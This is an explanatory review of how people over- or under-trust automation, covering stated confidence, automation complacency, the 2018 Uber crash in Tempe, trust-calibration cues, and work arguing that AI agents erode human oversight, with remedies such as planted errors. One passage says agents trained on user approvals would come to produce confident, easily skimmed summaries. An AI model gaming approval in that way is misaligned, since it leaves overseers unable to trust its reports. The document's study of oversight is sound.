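Once people have learned to rely on a machine's stated confidence, a wrong figure can do more harm than no figure. Suppose an operator who is right 83% of the time when working alone defers to a machine whenever it states 90% confidence. Deferring raises the operator's accuracy in those cases by 7 percentage points if the figure is accurate, but lowers it by 13 if the machine is right only 70% of the time.

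Calibrated estimates reduce this problem but do not eliminate it. In the vehicle experiment, one in ten "highly confident" recommendations was wrong, as the label implied. Students accepted 36% of these errors, compared with 26% of the more common errors labelled "somewhat confident".

Operators can learn to discount a figure that is always too high, but not one that is sometimes too high and sometimes too low for no visible reason. Tatasciore and colleagues warn of a particular danger when the automation lacks relevant information, because its stated confidence will not account for what makes the advice wrong. If the operator has that information, for example from a phone call about a closed road, it should override even a very confident recommendation.

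### When stated confidence helps

Comparing these experiments suggests four conditions for a benefit, although no single experiment varied all of them.

A confidence estimate has to distinguish cases where the machine is likely to be right from cases where it is likely to be wrong. The icing aid's estimates did this very well and the robot's random phrases didn't do it at all, yet people responded to both. Designers therefore can't treat people's willingness to follow an estimate as evidence that it is good. They have to check it against outcomes before showing it to anyone.

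The operator also needs a better option when confidence is low. A driver can look up and take the wheel, and a pilot can try another response to the ice. Parmar and Thomas's students could do little, because their unaided reading of the radar was close to guessing. They could still benefit from the probabilities, but mainly by following them. When the operator's judgment is no better than the machine's, low confidence should lead to a safer action, such as delaying the flight, rather than a request for the operator's opinion.

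Operators need enough time to act on a difference in stated confidence. In Kunze and colleagues' experiment, the takeover request left drivers seven seconds, but the displayed heartbeat had already been rising as the fog thickened, so they could start watching the road before they had to take over. If the display had shown the estimate only at the moment of failure, they would have had no time to prepare.

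Practice with feedback helps people learn how far to trust a stated probability. Parmar and Thomas's students saw how the weather developed after every practice decision, and their accuracy improved. Among students with the most accurate tool, those who did well in practice usually did well in the test (a correlation of 0.77). Among students who saw only the radar, the correlation was 0.16. One likely reason is that some students learned to use the probabilities in practice and kept doing so, while those with only the radar had little to learn. Because every student got feedback, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement depended on it.

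Feedback is not enough if the other conditions aren't met. Students in Tatasciore and colleagues' study learned the outcome of all 200 missions, but the labels could still add little. Feedback also didn't help students who used Wiczorek and Meyer's poor aid. They kept following some of its advice and kept doing worse than they had alone.

A designer can check much of this before building a display. Test records show how often the machine is right at each confidence level, and a short trial shows how often operators are right without the machine. If the formula above gives almost the same result with and without the confidence levels, a better display won't help much. It would be more useful to improve the estimate or give the operator a better way to respond.

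## Why do operators trust a machine too much, and what corrects it?

An operator who has watched a machine succeed a thousand times has good reason to check it less often. Over-trust often begins this way, and it does harm when the operator keeps the same habits after conditions change.

### Complacency and automation bias

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on two ways operators trust a machine too much. Complacency means checking a machine too little, usually because it has long been reliable, as when a drone operator answers email while the drone flies under a bridge. Automation bias means following a machine's advice without properly weighing other evidence, as when an operator sees a dark line across the video but flies on because the drone reports "no cable detected".

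Complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and their manual work competed with the machine for attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias either. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that attention is central to both complacency and automation bias. This helps explain why telling people to be careful achieves so little, since an operator with three screens has to neglect something and the obvious choice is the machine that never fails.

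In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people supervised an automated monitoring system while doing other tasks. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, those with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting the system's failures than those with varying reliability. When people had no other tasks, they detected failures efficiently in both conditions.

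Rare failures also give operators little chance to learn. If a machine fails once in 10,000 runs and its operator supervises 100 runs a day, the operator can usually skip every check for months without consequence. Each uneventful day makes the checks seem unnecessary.

Risk reports can make overtrust worse, because an operator may take silence as proof of safety. Suppose an attentive operator notices 85% of dangers unaided, and an alarm detects 80%. If the operator keeps watching and the two make their mistakes independently, together they catch 97%. If the operator looks up only when the alarm sounds, they catch at most 80%, less than the 85% an attentive operator would catch alone.

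### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

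| Seconds before impact | The car's system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not detected the woman | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected her and classified her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and predicted no collision | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Placed her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognized an emergency and began a one-second pause, without an alert | Looking down |
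| About 1 | Still pausing | Looked up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Handed over control | Turned the wheel |

The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h). The system had never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded its record of her movement, so it could not predict her path.

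Uber had added the one-second pause because it feared false alarms would make the car brake or swerve hard for no reason. During the pause, the system checked the hazard while the operator was supposed to notice it and take over. If, after the pause, hard braking could no longer prevent a collision, the system would only slow the car gently. The alert therefore came about 0.8 seconds after the operator had looked up.

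The operator had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and had looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Records from a video service show that the operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash.

An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would probably have been too late. About 19 minutes earlier, the operator had taken control three seconds after the system warned that it was about to disengage. The car needed another 2.1 seconds to stop. With those times, the operator would have needed a warning about five seconds before impact, when the system had not yet detected any danger. But its classification of the object kept changing, which was evidence that the classification was unreliable. A report such as "unidentified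 object ahead" might have helped, but only if such changes were uncommon on safe drives.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and called it a typical effect of automation complacency. One crash can't show how much the car's good record contributed, since people also look at their phones in ordinary cars. But Uber had made complacency likely. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and this operator had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode. Five months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It rarely reviewed footage from the camera facing the operator, although that footage had already shown 18 operators breaking its phone rules.

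Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic brakes during autonomous driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. The automatic brakes alone prevented the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but they support having a backup that works when the operator isn't watching.

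When testing resumed, Uber kept Volvo's systems on, removed the pause and put a second person in the car. If the operator looked away from the road for several seconds, a new camera system alerted them and sent a report to a supervisor.

### Cues triggered by behaviour

That camera responds to what the operator does. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested a similar idea for people who can choose between a machine and their own judgment. They define over-trust by two conditions:

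$$P_{\text{trust}} > \hat{P}_{\text{man}} \quad\text{and}\quad P_{\text{man}} > P_{\text{auto}}.$$

Here $P_{\text{trust}}$ is the machine's chance of success as the person sees it, and $\hat{P}_{\text{man}}$ is the person's estimate of their own. $P_{\text{auto}}$ and $P_{\text{man}}$ are the true chances for the machine and the person. The person thinks the machine is more likely to succeed when they are actually more likely to succeed themselves. Software can't observe this belief, so it infers it from the person's decision to use the machine.

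Participants flew a simulated drone along a road and looked for potholes at a series of checkpoints. At each one, they either used the drone's automatic inspection or examined the image themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time at the first six checkpoints. Then a thunderstorm began and the drone's accuracy fell to 50%, which a gauge on the screen showed. Participants who examined the images themselves during the storm were right 86% of the time.

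The software flagged a checkpoint if the participant chose the drone when a person would do better. It gave a cue if it had flagged the current checkpoint and at least one of the previous two. Depending on the group, the cue was a red warning sign, a falling tone, a drone with cartoon eyes, or the message "This choice might not be a good idea." A control group saw only the gauge. Of the 194 participants, 116 inspected enough checkpoints for the analysis. Most of the others had flown off course.

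| Cue | People | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, storm | Correct in storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Warning sign | 18 | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Tone | 22 | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 29 | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Cartoon eyes | 19 | 20% | 37% | 62% |

When the storm came, people without a cue did not significantly change how much they relied on the drone, while every group with a cue inspected significantly more images by hand. The written message worked best, and people who received it were also significantly better than the control group at telling potholes from clear road ($d'$ of 0.92 against 0.38). The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but they are about what we would expect from how often people inspected images by hand. Someone who inspects 63% of images by hand at 86% accuracy and leaves the rest to the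 drone should be right 73% of the time.

Time pressure may explain some of the reliance. Participants had 510 seconds for 22 checkpoints. The researchers estimated that inspecting all of them by hand would take 550 seconds, while leaving them all to the drone would take 440. Participants therefore had time to inspect 14 by hand, enough for most of the storm, but this would not have been obvious to them in flight.

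The experiment also can't show that the timing of the cue mattered, because the message was more explicit than the gauge and appeared beside the button people had just pressed. A comparison group that saw the same message at every checkpoint in the storm would have shown whether waiting for signs of over-trust added anything.

In a second experiment, reported in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* (2020), Okamura and Yamada changed the weather twice and also gave the written cue to people who used the drone too little. Seventy people inspected eight checkpoints in each spell of weather.

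| Weather | Cue | Inspected by hand in each spell |
|---|---|---|
| Good, bad, good | No | 23%, 28%, 26% |
| Good, bad, good | Yes | 19%, 50%, 22% |
| Bad, good, bad | No | 46%, 32%, 63% |
| Bad, good, bad | Yes | 45%, 22%, 71% |

People given cues went back to using the drone when the weather improved, so the cues had not simply made them avoid automation. But even with the cues, people who had started in good weather left half of the bad-weather inspections to the drone.

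The detection rule needs a good estimate of the machine's reliability, which the experimenters knew because they had set it. If the estimate is too high, the rule will treat the operator's reliance as justified and the machine will give no cue. The system in Tempe would have had this problem, because it didn't recognize the danger until 1.2 seconds before impact. A camera that detects where the operator is looking doesn't need an estimate of the car's reliability.

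### Is more trust the right target?

In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (2025), Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues built a system that estimates a person's trust and uses the estimate to decide when to ask for help. Sixteen engineers and scientists at HRL Laboratories, a research company, worked in turn with two image classifiers that each labelled 80% of images correctly. One used the probability it gave its chosen label as its confidence, while the other got its confidence from a separate network trained to predict whether the label was right.

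In the first round, with eight people, the classifier requested help when its confidence fell below a threshold, which started at 50%. The threshold dropped by five points whenever the person ignored a request and rose by five whenever the person stepped in without one. In the second round, with eight other people, one neural network predicted the person's trust, and another used that prediction and the classifier's confidence to determine when to request help.

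Better self-assessment raised trust ratings by 34% in the first round and 52% in the second, or roughly 40% overall. In the first round, the team's accuracy rose from 90% to 95%. Both classifiers used the same method to respond to the person, so these gains come from better self-assessment. The experiment doesn't show whether estimating trust helped.

The teams made half as many mistakes, although accuracy rose much less than trust. On average, people let 2.4 wrong labels through per 50 images instead of 4.8, and needlessly took over from the classifier 4.1 times instead of 9.4. These counts are a better target than trust ratings, which don't show whether people relied on the machine in the right cases.

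Warmsley and colleagues say their aim is not merely to inflate trust, which could lead to over-reliance in later tasks. They call the increase in trust a by-product of calibration. A follow-up could test this by giving the same people unfamiliar images on which the classifier's self-assessment is poor. If they kept accepting its labels, the extra trust would have led to over-reliance.

If the operator ignores ten requests for help and never helps without being asked, the first-round threshold reaches zero and the classifier stops sending requests. This spares a busy operator some interruptions, but a complacent one would get less and less warning.

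### Does supervision wear down the supervisor?

Cues and requests help only if the operator can do the job once alerted. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that AI agents erode this ability. They start from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a machine does, the less its operator practises the work and follows what is happening, and the less prepared they are to step in. Agents also produce plans, commands and approval requests faster than anyone can review them. If developers then train agents on users' approvals, tired users will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim.

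The argument is plausible, but the evidence for lasting damage is thin. It includes developers' accounts of losing concentration and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither measures whether months of supervising agents make someone worse at catching an agent's errors.

One reply is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people only have to judge a search engine's results, while they have to authorize an agent's actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. Anthropic's usage data offer some support for adaptation, since experienced users of Claude Code interrupted it more often than new users did, but the data don't show whether they did so at the right moments. A better test would give the same faulty work to long-term agent users and to similar people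 who had kept doing the job by hand.

Another reply is that supervision may not need all the skills that people lose. A programmer who has forgotten the syntax of a database command can still know that nobody should delete the customer records. This reply is weaker for subtle errors, which a reviewer may recognize only after years of making and fixing similar ones.

### Practice, planted errors and judging first

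Practice with failures can teach people when a machine is unreliable. In Okamura and Yamada's second experiment, people who began in bad weather and never received a cue still increased their manual inspections from 32% to 63% when bad weather returned. They may have learned what the gauge meant during the first spell of bad weather, although the experiment was not designed to test this.

But knowing that a machine can fail doesn't keep operators watching it. Uber's operators trained for at least three weeks, including closed-track exercises with motorized pedestrian dummies. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency.

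Planted errors test whether reviewers are paying attention while they work. Airport scanners can insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and record whether the screener notices. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in agents' work in the same way, and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. Suppose a reviewer sees 100 actions a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous. The reviewer would see a dangerous action about once every ten working days. Adding two harmless fakes a day would give them something to find every day, and their supervisors could record how often they find it.

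That record takes time to become reliable, and a manager who judged reviewers on ten fakes would often be wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors in the long run will catch six or fewer of the ten about 12% of the time, and one who has slipped to 50% will catch seven or more about 17% of the time. The fakes also have to resemble real errors, or reviewers will learn to spot only the fakes. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use such monitoring to judge staff performance instead of supporting oversight.

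If people record their own judgment before they see the machine's, the machine can't influence that judgment, and agreement between the two is better evidence that the answer is right. In the vehicle experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, which involved a choice between two options, the person was right 83% of the time and the machine 75%. If their errors are independent, they will agree in about two thirds of cases, and the shared answer will be right 94% of the time. The person can then concentrate on the cases where they disagree. In practice, the same cases are often hard for both, so agreement will be weaker evidence than this.

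This remedy slows every decision, and Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance. It is also useless when a driver must respond within two seconds. For a coding agent, a user could list the files a task should change before seeing which ones the agent proposes to change. A mismatch would be easy to spot, even for someone who couldn't have written the command.

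### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, in a way that enables the people overseeing them to remain aware of automation bias. The Act describes this bias as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. The article was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

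Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, so awareness of it is a modest requirement. A warning in the manual could make overseers aware of the bias without changing what they do. To find out whether its overseers could resist the bias, a provider would have to give them some wrong outputs and count how many they rejected.
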